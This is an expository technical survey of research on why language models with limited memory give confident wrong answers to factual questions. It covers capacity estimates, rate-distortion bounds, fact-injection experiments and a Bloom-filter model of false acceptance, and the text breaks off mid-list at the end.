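# Measuring factual accuracy in language models with limited memory: abstention, forgetting and confident error

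## Factual questions, stored knowledge and the ways an answer can fail

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first fit it to an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust how it responds to people (post-training). Whatever it retains from the text is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights don't contain a list of facts that anyone could read. A model can usually name the capital of Mongolia without looking it up, but it may also give the wrong birthday for a little-known person in the same tone.

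Researchers test what a model's weights store by asking closed-book questions, which the model must answer without a search engine or supplied documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020) likens the usual arrangement, in which a system may consult an outside source, to an open-book exam, and reports experiments without such a source. The restriction matters because a model with search can correctly answer a question about someone's birthday even if its weights never stored the date.

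### Facts with a rule behind them and facts without

A model can work out some facts without having stored them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example 572 < 120523, which any system that has learned to compare numbers can settle even if it has never seen that comparison. The paper contrasts this with arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) uses the term *random fact* for a fact with no inferable pattern, which a model can know only by storing it.

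A birthday is the standard example of a fact that can't be inferred from others like it, since knowing ten million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of a research paper with the same title, compares two ways of labelling pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog" reliably, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however good it is.

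Family relations are only partly random. Suppose the training text states that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father. Both are random facts, since nothing else in the world implies them. But once a model has stored them, it can in principle also answer who Carla's grandmother is, who Ana's grandchild is and who Ben's daughter is, even if no document states those answers. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) model this mathematically in *The Cost of Compression*, where one base fact fixes the answers to a block of derived questions. This structure lets a model answer more questions with the same memory, but the base facts still have to fit in that memory.

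A model that has stored a base fact may still fail to derive another fact from it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in both directions, such as where a given band played its first concert and which band played its first concert at a given club. Among the facts that GPT-5 demonstrably held, it correctly answered 82.9% of the questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% of the reversed ones. A wrong answer about a grandmother could therefore mean that the model lacks a fact or that it failed to make an inference. Birthdays test storage more directly because recalling them requires no inference.

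### Three ways to miss a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to give a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

The model could instead have abstained by replying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines *abstention* as refusal to answer, and treats it as a spectrum that includes replies that decline and then guess anyway. The paper's grounds for abstaining are that the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack confidence in its answer, or an answer may conflict with human values such as privacy. A question about someone's birthday can fall under any of these. A model might withhold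 a private person's date of birth to protect their privacy, even if it could have given the date correctly.

*Forgetting* is a failure to return or recognise a fact that was in the training data, because the weights kept too little information about it. If Kalai's birthday was in DeepSeek's training text but the weights lost it, the model might reply "I don't know" or give a wrong date, such as 15 June. A tester can't identify forgetting from the reply alone and also has to know that the fact was in the training data.

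A *confident error* is a false claim that the model states or accepts with the same confidence it gives to true ones. "Hallucination", the usual word for plausible falsehoods, is a broader term. Each of DeepSeek's three dates reads like a confident error because it comes with no sign of doubt. But the model gave a different date on each of three attempts, which suggests, though the sample is small, that it favoured none of them strongly. A tester could have detected this by repeating the question. If the model had answered 15 June 99 times in 100, as consistently as it gives Einstein's birthday, repetition would not have helped.

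An abstention is just as hard to interpret. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may be able to produce it under other conditions, may have seen it in training and lost it, or may never have seen it. Wang and colleagues separate the last two cases in their theory, and they can do so in experiments because they invent the facts and choose which ones to train on. Outsiders can't separate them in an ordinary commercial model because its training data is secret.

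Calderon and colleagues show that models can hold facts they fail to produce. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date, either by finishing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did this for 95–98% of the facts. When asked without the passage, and without writing out their reasoning first, the same models failed on 26–34%. By the definition above this is not forgetting, because the information is still in the weights. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model counted as holding a fact if it succeeded on either passage task, but as knowing it only if it succeeded on all four plain questions, two of them reversed. The grading also leaves out unattempted answers, so the study doesn't measure how often a model abstains on a fact it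 holds.

### Answering a question and judging a claim

"When is Maria Lind's birthday?" and "Maria Lind's birthday is 14 March: true or false?" draw on the same stored fact. To answer the question, a model must pick one of 365 dates (ignoring leap years) or abstain, whereas to judge the claim it only has to accept or reject it. A blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right on the question and a 1 in 2 chance on the claim, if true and false claims are equally common.

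Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relate generating statements to judging whether they are valid. They turn any text-generating model into a classifier that accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The bound is approximate because it includes two corrections. One is small when wrong claims far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. The factor of two is easiest to see with birthdays absent from the training data, where the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time, while a model that names a date is nearly always wrong.

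A model can also pass one task and fail the other in practice. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reversed questions gave models trouble, but they were no harder than direct ones when the correct answer appeared among four options.

Testing whether a model can judge claims requires some claims that it should reject. A *non-fact* is a plausible claim that is false, or that counts as false because it is not among the known facts. Under this definition, even a person's true birthday is a non-fact if the model has never seen it. Guo and Li make this "closed-world" assumption because a model has no grounds for accepting a random fact it has never seen, and so should reject it. The task then tests only memory, since the model has to distinguish the known facts from all other claims.

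Two rates then describe how a judge performs. *Recall* is the share of true facts that the model accepts (or, when the task is answering, the share it answers correctly). The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of non-facts that it accepts as true. Take an invented test of 1,000 true birthday claims and 1,000 false ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
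| Non-facts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 900/1,000, or 90%, and the false-acceptance rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. About 95% of the 950 claims that the model accepted are true. But that share depends on the tester's choice to use equal numbers of facts and non-facts, so a false-acceptance rate means little unless one knows how many non-facts there are to accept. Each correct birthday claim has 364 incorrect alternatives, so the full set of possible claims about these 1,000 people contains 364,000 non-facts. At the same two rates, the model would accept 18,200 of them along with its 900 facts, and fewer than one in twenty accepted claims would be true.

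### Bits, confidence and KL divergence

Information theory measures storage in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among ten equally likely answers takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a birthday takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5. A model's *memory budget* for a set of facts is the number of bits its weights hold about those facts. Guo and Li stress that this can be far smaller than one would expect from the number of weights.

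Most judges produce a score before a verdict. This score, called *confidence*, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a claim is true. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a set of 4,326 short factual questions, describes two ways to estimate a model's confidence from its answers. One is to ask the model to state a percentage along with its answer, and the other is to ask the same question 100 times and count how often each answer appears. A threshold turns the score into a verdict, for example "accept above 0.8". Raising the threshold can lower the false-acceptance rate, but it can also lower recall. The model's operating point is the false-acceptance rate and recall at the chosen threshold.

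*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster can be calibrated but still useless if she quotes the annual average every day. Similarly, a model could give every date a probability of 1/365 of being any person's birthday. The models that OpenAI tested in 2024 were not calibrated, because they consistently overstated their confidence, but they were more accurate when they stated higher confidence.

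*Log-loss* penalises a model according to its confidence in a claim and whether the claim is true. If the model gives the claim confidence x, the penalty is −ln x when the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) when it is false. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a true claim and 2.30 for a false one. The penalty for full confidence in a false claim is infinite. The average penalty is lowest when the model's confidence equals the probability that the claim is true. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.3, 0.76 at 0.1 and 1.64 at 0.9. Pretraining minimises a closely related quantity, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the training text. Kalai and colleagues use this in their 2025 paper to explain why models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining.

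The last tool compares two whole sets of scores. Write P for the distribution of a model's scores on facts and Q for the distribution of its scores on non-facts. If P and Q are identical, the model cannot tell the two apart and needs no memory of the facts at all. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far P departs from Q. For each possible score s, take log₂ of P(s)/Q(s), then average over the scores that facts receive:

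KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · log₂ [P(s)/Q(s)]

Suppose there are only two scores, accept and reject, and the model accepts every fact and 5% of non-facts. The "reject" term is zero because the model never rejects a fact, which leaves 1 × log₂(1/0.05) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

A long list of random rules, fixed in advance, illustrates why limiting false acceptances takes memory. Each rule accepts an arbitrary 5% of all claims, so about one rule in twenty accepts any given fact, and recording which rule to use takes about log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Each additional fact makes the search for a rule that accepts them all about twenty times longer and adds another 4.3 bits to the record. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is exactly the smallest KL divergence compatible with the permitted error. At full recall, each halving of the false-acceptance rate requires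 one more bit per fact.

Storing a birthday outright takes 8.5 bits. With 4.3 bits, about half as much memory, a judge can accept every true birthday it was trained on, but it will also accept around 18 wrong dates for each person. Because it has only two scores available, it gives those wrong dates the same score as the right one.

A tester who counts only correct answers may miss all of this. On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI reports 24% correct for its o4-mini model and 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because o4-mini abstained on only 1% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Even with the error and abstention rates, a tester can't tell which of the missed facts were in the training data, or which wrong answers the model gave as confidently as right ones. Guo and Li argue that limited memory by itself pushes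 a well-trained model towards confident error. A tester therefore needs to know which failure to expect when memory is limited, and whether the test would reveal it.

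## How much a model can store, and what happens to facts that do not fit

Researchers can measure how much a model stores by training it on randomly generated facts, whose information content they can calculate. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented populations of between 10,000 and 10 million people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun, choosing each at random from a fixed list. (The biographies also named the city where the person worked, but the employer determined it.) With 200 possible birth cities, 300 universities, 263 employers and so on, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. The researchers wrote these details into short biographies with varied wording and used only those biographies to train models from scratch, presenting each fact 1,000 times. The models had between 1 million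 and 500 million parameters (trainable weights).

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the stored bits from the probability that a model gave to the true details at the points where a biography states them. A model that knows the lists of options but nothing about a particular person is missing all 47.6 bits. If −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true details averages 10 bits after training, the model must hold the other 37.6, so a half-learned fact counts in part. Allen-Zhu and Li added the bits needed to tell which names exist, out of 160 million possible ones, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

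Across the range of sizes, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 3.8 million of these invented people. Capacity barely changed when the researchers varied the models' depth or width, switched to the LLaMA or Mistral design, or had another model rewrite the biographies in more natural prose. Rounding each trained weight from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 2025 conference version of *Physics of Language Models* still gives the figure as 2 bits per parameter.

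Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. This figure is a fourteenfold extrapolation from their largest model. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is even less certain, because it rests on their estimate that the texts total 20.5 billion words and their belief that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

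### Other estimates of the ceiling

Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, separate what a model retains about a particular dataset from what it learns about the process that produced the data. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so whatever a model retains about them is memorisation. As the dataset grows, the amount memorised rises until the model is full, then levels off. They estimate this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, both in their first version of May 2025 and in the 2026 conference paper.

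*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same method to models that learn random labels, at six widths with two runs each, and gets a much lower figure of about 0.78 bits per parameter. That figure comes from the largest amounts the models stored at the dataset sizes tried, so it isn't an upper limit on what the design could hold. Still, the estimates range from under 1 bit to 3.6 bits per parameter, which is a good reason not to apply any one of them to a different model or kind of data. In all three studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

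Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute even that. They trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on random facts written as triples, like "Paris, capital of, France", and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every triple. They tuned the training settings by automated search and showed each fact to a model up to 40,000 times, 40 times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li did. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of that number. They blame the less favourable trend in earlier work on short training and limited tuning.

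A model's total size depends on more than its width. A transformer also has a table with a row of weights for each item in its vocabulary. In these experiments each entity was a vocabulary item, so the table grew along with the facts. Some part of the model had to grow. If each of N random facts has at least two possible answers, there are at least 2^N combinations of answers, and weights of fixed precision can cover them all only if the total number of weights grows in proportion to N. Basareh and colleagues show that the rest of the network can stay surprisingly small, which is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter overall. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for each new person in its training data.

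### What is left for one kind of fact

These ceilings apply to models trained only on the tested facts, with many exposures to each. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The researchers then kept the useful facts at 100 exposures but added junk text, which made up seven of every eight training tokens (words or pieces of words). Capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. If that rate carried over to a model with 7 billion parameters, it would store 350 million bits instead of 14 billion.

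The models could still store the facts. When the researchers put a marker in front of every useful passage, like a web address before a Wikipedia article, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. More repetition also helped. At 1,000 exposures, the models with junk in their training text stored only 1.3 times less than models without junk had stored at 100. How much of a family of facts a model stores therefore depends on how often the facts appear, what surrounds them and how easily the model can pick them out.

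Facts also share the weights with everything else a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's parameters into a share for facts, a share for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and a share for language itself. This division is conceptual, because nobody can measure the three shares by inspecting a model. Since facts get only part of the parameters, the parameter count gives only a loose upper limit on how many facts fit. A tester who wants to know whether ten million birthdays fit in a model therefore has to measure its capacity for birthdays.

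### Error on seen facts and error on all questions

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues worked out what must happen when the facts exceed the budget. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers, and chance alone decides which answer is right. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and may keep at most B bits about them. It must then answer a question picked at random from all N. The expected share of wrong answers, E, satisfies

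E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The right-hand side adds two kinds of error. The learner has seen the question with probability M/N, and δ*(B/M) is the lowest error rate achievable on seen facts with B/M bits for each. The question is new with probability 1 − M/N, and the learner can then only guess among K answers, so it is wrong 1 − 1/K of the time. Wang and colleagues call the error on seen facts compression distortion, which is forgetting in the terms used here, and the error on new facts missing coverage.

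The function δ* comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that calculates how many bits one can save by tolerating some errors. If a learner may get a share D of the facts wrong, the bits it needs per fact are

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1), where h(D) = −D · log₂ D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D)

With no errors, an answer takes log₂ K bits. Allowing errors saves h(D) bits by not recording which facts come out wrong, and D · log₂(K − 1) bits by not recording the right answers to those facts. When D reaches 1 − 1/K, the error rate of blind guessing, no bits are needed. δ* is the inverse of this formula and gives the smallest D achievable with a given number of bits.

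The proof starts from the fact that B bits of memory can hold at most B bits of information about the M answers. The learner can't add to that information when it answers, so it has on average at most B/M bits per seen fact, and R(D) gives the errors this limit makes unavoidable. Wang and colleagues also show that known coding methods come arbitrarily close to the bound as the number of facts grows.

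Their worked case has N = 5,000 questions, K = 10 answers and B = 160 bits. One answer takes 3.32 bits, so about 48 facts fit without loss. The table shows values calculated from the formula, without using a language model, for a learner that spreads its 160 bits evenly over everything it has seen.

| Facts seen (M) | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
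| 50 | 3.2 | 0.011 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.275 | 0.888 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.875 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

With 50 facts, the learner answers nearly all of them correctly. With 2,000, it gets about 426 of the seen facts right, including 200 it would have got by guessing. Its correct answers over all 5,000 questions still rise from about 545 to about 725, because it has a faint trace of many more facts. A tester who knew only the overall score would report an improvement and miss the drop in accuracy on seen facts from 99% to 21%. The tester has to score seen and unseen facts separately to detect that drop.

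With 1,000 seen facts, raising the memory B from 640 to 2,560 bits cuts the error on those facts from 0.531 to 0.096. Error is also lower when one fact answers several questions. If each base fact determines the answers to ten questions, 250 base facts cover half of the 5,000 questions. With 160 bits of memory, the overall error is then 0.716, compared with 0.882 when every answer is independent.

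### Choosing what to remember

An ideal learner could ignore extra facts and do as well as before, so the bound does not imply that more data must harm a learner. Wang and colleagues express this by letting the learner choose how many of the M seen facts to store and guess the rest. A larger M only adds options, so the lowest achievable overall error can level off but cannot rise. Overall error can get worse with more data only if something else goes wrong, such as new facts interfering with old ones or a test that concentrates on the facts competing for space.

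When a learner must always answer and only the overall share of correct answers counts, the best use of a small memory is to store nearly every fact imprecisely. Storing 48 facts perfectly and forgetting the other thousands gives an overall error of 0.891, however many facts the learner sees. Spreading the same 160 bits over 2,000 facts lowers the error to 0.855, because the first fraction of a bit stored about a fact improves accuracy more than the last. Going from nothing to 0.32 bits lowers the error by about 0.25, while going from 2.56 bits to the full 3.32 lowers it by only 0.10. Reaching this optimum requires codes that store many facts jointly, and a trained network is not guaranteed to find anything like them.

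If the learner may abstain, it can store 48 facts exactly, answer those 48 questions, decline the other 4,952 and make no errors, though it then answers under 1% of what it is asked. But it also needs a record of which 48 questions it can answer. Wang and colleagues' main bound favours the learner by leaving out the memory this record needs. Identifying 48 questions out of 5,000 would take about 387 bits, more than twice the entire memory budget. They also give a version of the bound that subtracts these bits from the budget, which in this example leaves no memory for the answers.

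### Injecting facts into real models

To look for the same pattern in language models, Wang and colleagues took existing models and trained them further on invented facts. Each fact paired a random string with a random digit from 0 to 9, so a blind guess is wrong 90% of the time. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights the method adds, and the researchers used it as a stand-in for memory. These are the error rates of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on direct questions about the facts it had just seen:

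| Facts injected | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 2,048 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| 8,192 | 0.704 | 0.382 | 0.105 |
| 28,672 | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.712 |

Error rises with the number of facts, and at higher ranks the rise starts at a larger number of facts. At rank 16, three larger models behaved much like Qwen3-8B. With 8,192 facts, the error was 0.291 for Qwen3-32B, 0.334 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and 0.431 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each word. With 28,672 facts, the error was above 0.8 for all three.

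When questions were reworded, errors appeared at smaller numbers of facts. With 512 facts, the DeepSeek-trained model was wrong on 3.5% of direct questions, 15.2% of paraphrases and 19.4% of questions that restated the relation between string and digit. With 8,192 facts, the rates were 33.4%, 57.1% and 62.6%. Its error rate on strings absent from its training data stayed between 88.9% and 90.2%, which is consistent with guessing. A test with only direct questions can therefore count a fact as known when the model would get it wrong if the question were worded slightly differently.

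The experiments on structured facts fit the theory less well. When every ten questions shared one base fact, error on 8,192 questions dropped from 0.447 to 0.091, as the theory predicts. But error was 0.563 on 28,672 questions, which rested on 2,868 base facts. With independent facts, the models' error was 0.083 on 2,048 facts and 0.447 on 8,192, so if only the base facts took up memory, 2,868 of them should have produced an error between those two values. The derived answers seem to have taken up memory as well.

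Wang and colleagues warn against equating LoRA rank with the B bits of their theory, and the small amount of data and training in their experiment is another reason for caution. The largest load, 28,672 random digits, comes to about 95,000 bits. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even the rank-4 version adds around 3 million trainable weights, so the model was failing at a few hundredths of a bit per added weight, far below 2. Each fact also appeared only 20 times in training, in two wordings over ten passes, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to fill a model. The rise in error may be due as much to short training as to limited capacity, and a higher rank could help simply by speeding up learning.

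The scoring also doesn't distinguish abstention or confident error from other wrong answers. Any reply without a digit counted as wrong, so "I don't know" would have scored the same as a wrong digit, and the researchers don't report how confident the model was in its wrong digits. The probes show that the model recalls seen facts less reliably as the load grows, but they can't show whether it could detect that it had lost a fact.

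### Rules and random facts in one budget

A model that learns family relations needs both the names of the parents and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study how rules and facts compete for space. They call the random facts "atomic" and the facts that follow from them by a rule "composite". In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, the two parent links are atomic, and the fact that Ana is Carla's grandmother is composite.

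Their accounting uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let W stand for the trained weights, S for the training set, Θ for the rules and F for the atomic facts. Let Z be the full list of true facts, atomic and composite, and let T record which of them happened to be in the training set. Then

I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; F | Θ) + I(W; T | Z)

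The left side is everything the weights retain about the training set. It divides into what they retain about the rules, about the atomic facts once the rules are known, and about which true facts were in the training set. Xu and colleagues call the last part excess memorisation because it does not help the model tell true from false. Suppose a model scores "Ana is Carla's grandmother" higher than an equally true claim about another family, only because the first sentence was in its training data. The model has used memory to record which sentences it was trained on, without learning anything more about the families.

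All three draw on one budget, so a bound follows. Assume that atomic facts are rare among the plausible claims, that the model accepts every one of them, and that its weights retain at most C bits about the training set. Then

C_rule + C_gen + n · log₂(1/β) ≤ C

Here n is the number of atomic facts and β is the false-acceptance rate on atomic claims. C_rule is the memory the rules must take up. If all possible sets of rules are equally likely and the model always recovers the right one, C_rule is log₂ of the number of possible sets. C_gen is a lower bound on excess memorisation, calculated from how much better the model does on training facts than on held-out facts.

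Suppose a model has a budget of 10,000 bits and 1,000 atomic facts to store. If the facts use the whole budget, each gets 10 bits, and the false-acceptance rate can be as low as 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the rules take 6,000 bits, each fact gets 4, and the rate can't go below 1 in 16, or about 6%. At that limit, the model would accept every true atomic claim and reason correctly from it, but it would also accept one in sixteen false ones. The bound gives the lowest possible false-acceptance rate for a given division of memory. It doesn't predict how a real model divides its memory, which depends on training.

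Xu and colleagues tested the idea with small transformers, from 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters, trained from scratch on an artificial network of entities and relations. They set the acceptance threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact, so that it accepted all of them, and counted false atomic claims that scored at least as high as false acceptances. In one experiment they kept the number of training facts the same (24,704 atomic and as many composite) and varied the number of rules behind the composite facts (16, 256 or 6,400). At a given model size, more rules led to more false acceptances. Larger models had fewer, and the size needed to reach zero depended on the number of rules.

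In another experiment, they fixed the number of rules at 4,096 and varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep false acceptances low, while large models were less sensitive to the share. Adding examples of reasoning to the training data therefore didn't reliably help these models tell true atomic facts from false ones.

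That fits the theory, but the experiment with different numbers of rules changes more than the memory that rules take up. With 16 rules, 24,704 composite facts give a model about 1,500 examples of each rule. With 6,400 rules, there are about four examples of each, so every rule is much harder to learn. The threshold for accepting a claim is set at the score of the lowest-scoring true fact, atomic or composite, so one badly learned rule can lower it enough to admit false atomic claims that the model scored well below the true atomic ones. Some of the extra false acceptances may therefore come from rules the models failed to learn rather than from worse memory for atomic facts. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and did not measure the separate information terms. Counting false acceptances with a threshold set on atomic facts alone would help show how much of the effect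 comes from competition for memory.

### Rare and common facts in deployed models

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided how often each fact appeared in training. Facts are repeated far less evenly in ordinary training text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large crawl of the web might include the capital of the United States a million times, while a little-known person's birthday may appear once. When a model can't store everything, training strongly favors keeping the frequent facts, because it rewards predicting text and those facts come up more often. Frequency could then determine which facts the model stores, a choice that Wang and colleagues leave to an ideal learner.

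Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. They range from well-known facts to details such as the founding year of a minor museum, or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist together with one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Larger models could answer questions from more obscure tiers, but even the largest could not reliably answer questions about researchers whose work had 10 to 50 citations.

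Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the gain per month was indistinguishable from zero, although small models improved quickly at reasoning over the same period. This would be expected if better training methods can compress skills but not facts such as birthdays.

Two features of the test weaken the evidence somewhat. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also builds part of the link between size and accuracy into the test. The score also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish abstentions from false answers. Li notes that in heavily safety-tuned models, refusals can make measured knowledge tens of percentage points too low.

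The gap between rare and common subjects also appears when models write freely. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of how to limit the copying of copyrighted text, measured the share of true claims in short biographies written by models, grouping the subjects by how often they occur in text. Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion parameters, was substantially less accurate on rare and very rare people than on frequent ones. TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, had poor accuracy in every group.

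The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may store some rare facts but fail to retrieve them. The evidence above therefore does not prove that the missing facts are gone.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when a rare fact is missing, models often produce fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. Li gives an example from a student hacking contest at a Chinese university, whose challenges have odd Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o had retained the better-known fact that the contest existed, but made up the names of its challenges when asked about it. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from 2023.

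## Why a model with limited memory accepts false claims

Guo and Li, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that a model with a small memory uses it best by accepting some false claims, rather than rejecting claims about facts it has lost or giving them a middling score. If a model judges claims about random facts and log-loss measures its errors, it needs the least memory to reach a given loss when it gives every fact and some non-facts the same high score. They get this result by treating a language model like a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970.

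### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. It accepts every member of the set but sometimes also accepts an item that isn't in it. A browser could use one to check web addresses against a list of dangerous sites without storing the list.

The filter starts as a row of bits, all 0. To add an address, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which is a fixed procedure that turns any text into an arbitrary-looking position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the address was never added. If they are all 1, the filter accepts it. An address that was added always passes because adding it set all its bits to 1 and nothing resets them. An address that was never added also passes if other addresses happen to have set all its bits to 1.

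With 10 bits of memory per member and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter accepts about 0.8% of non-members. It needs no more memory for long addresses than for short words, because it doesn't store the text. Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that a filter which accepts every member and a share ε of non-members needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per member, provided the members are a tiny fraction of all possible items. For 0.8% that minimum is about 7 bits, so the Bloom filter uses about 3 bits more per member than it must.

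### A language model as a filter

Guo and Li start with a large collection of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date. A random n of these claims are facts, and the rest are non-facts. A learner is trained on data that shows which claims are facts, and it keeps a memory state, which for a language model is its weights. Later, it receives a single claim and computes a confidence score from only that claim and its memory state. The memory budget is the mutual information between the weights and the set of facts, so information in the weights about grammar or arithmetic doesn't count towards it.

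They also assume that the learner treats all claims alike, so the distribution of a claim's score depends only on whether the claim is a fact. This assumption loses no generality when the facts are chosen at random, because randomly shuffling the claims before training makes any learner behave this way without changing its average errors. As before, P is the distribution of scores on facts and Q is the distribution on non-facts. A Bloom filter is one such learner, with only two possible scores.

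The main theorem applies when there are many facts but they make up a vanishing share of the plausible claims. Someone sets a limit on the average error on facts and another on the average error on non-facts. The fewest bits per fact that can meet both limits is then

min KL(P‖Q),

the smallest divergence among all pairs P and Q that respect the limits. No learner can manage with less, and some learners come arbitrarily close. A companion theorem adds that if only one pair reaches the minimum, any learner that uses close to the minimum memory must have scores distributed close to that pair. This is how a bound on memory becomes a prediction about the kind of errors an efficient learner makes.

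### Why the divergence runs from facts to non-facts

Nearly every claim is a non-fact, so a scoring rule chosen without knowing the facts would give the facts scores distributed like Q, just as it does for non-facts. The probability that such a rule would, by luck, give n facts scores that look like draws from P is about 2^(−n · KL(P‖Q)). Recording which rule does this therefore takes about n · KL(P‖Q) bits, as with the earlier list of random accept-or-reject rules.

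The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), gives the wrong answer for filters. A filter that accepts every member and 1 in 32 outsiders has KL(P‖Q) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits. But its KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because it rejects most outsiders and never rejects a member, which leads to a division by zero. Such filters exist and use little memory.

The proof that no learner can use less memory leads to the same direction. Pick a claim at random, and let p be the probability that it is a fact. The score's information about whether it is one, divided by p to give bits per fact, is

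KL(P‖M) + [(1 − p)/p] · KL(Q‖M), where M = p·P + (1 − p)·Q

M is the distribution of scores over all claims. As facts become rarer, M approaches Q, and the first term becomes KL(P‖Q). In the second term, KL(Q‖M) shrinks with the square of p, so the term vanishes even after dividing by p. The weights must contain at least as much information about the facts as the scores do. Summing this information over all claims gives the bound, apart from a correction that disappears as the number of facts grows.

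### One score for every fact

Now let log-loss measure the errors, with an average loss of at most a on facts and at most b on non-facts. If these limits are loose enough (e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ ≤ 1), a learner can meet them by giving every claim the same score, with no memory at all. Otherwise Guo and Li prove that exactly one arrangement is best:

- Every fact gets the score x* = e⁻ᵃ.
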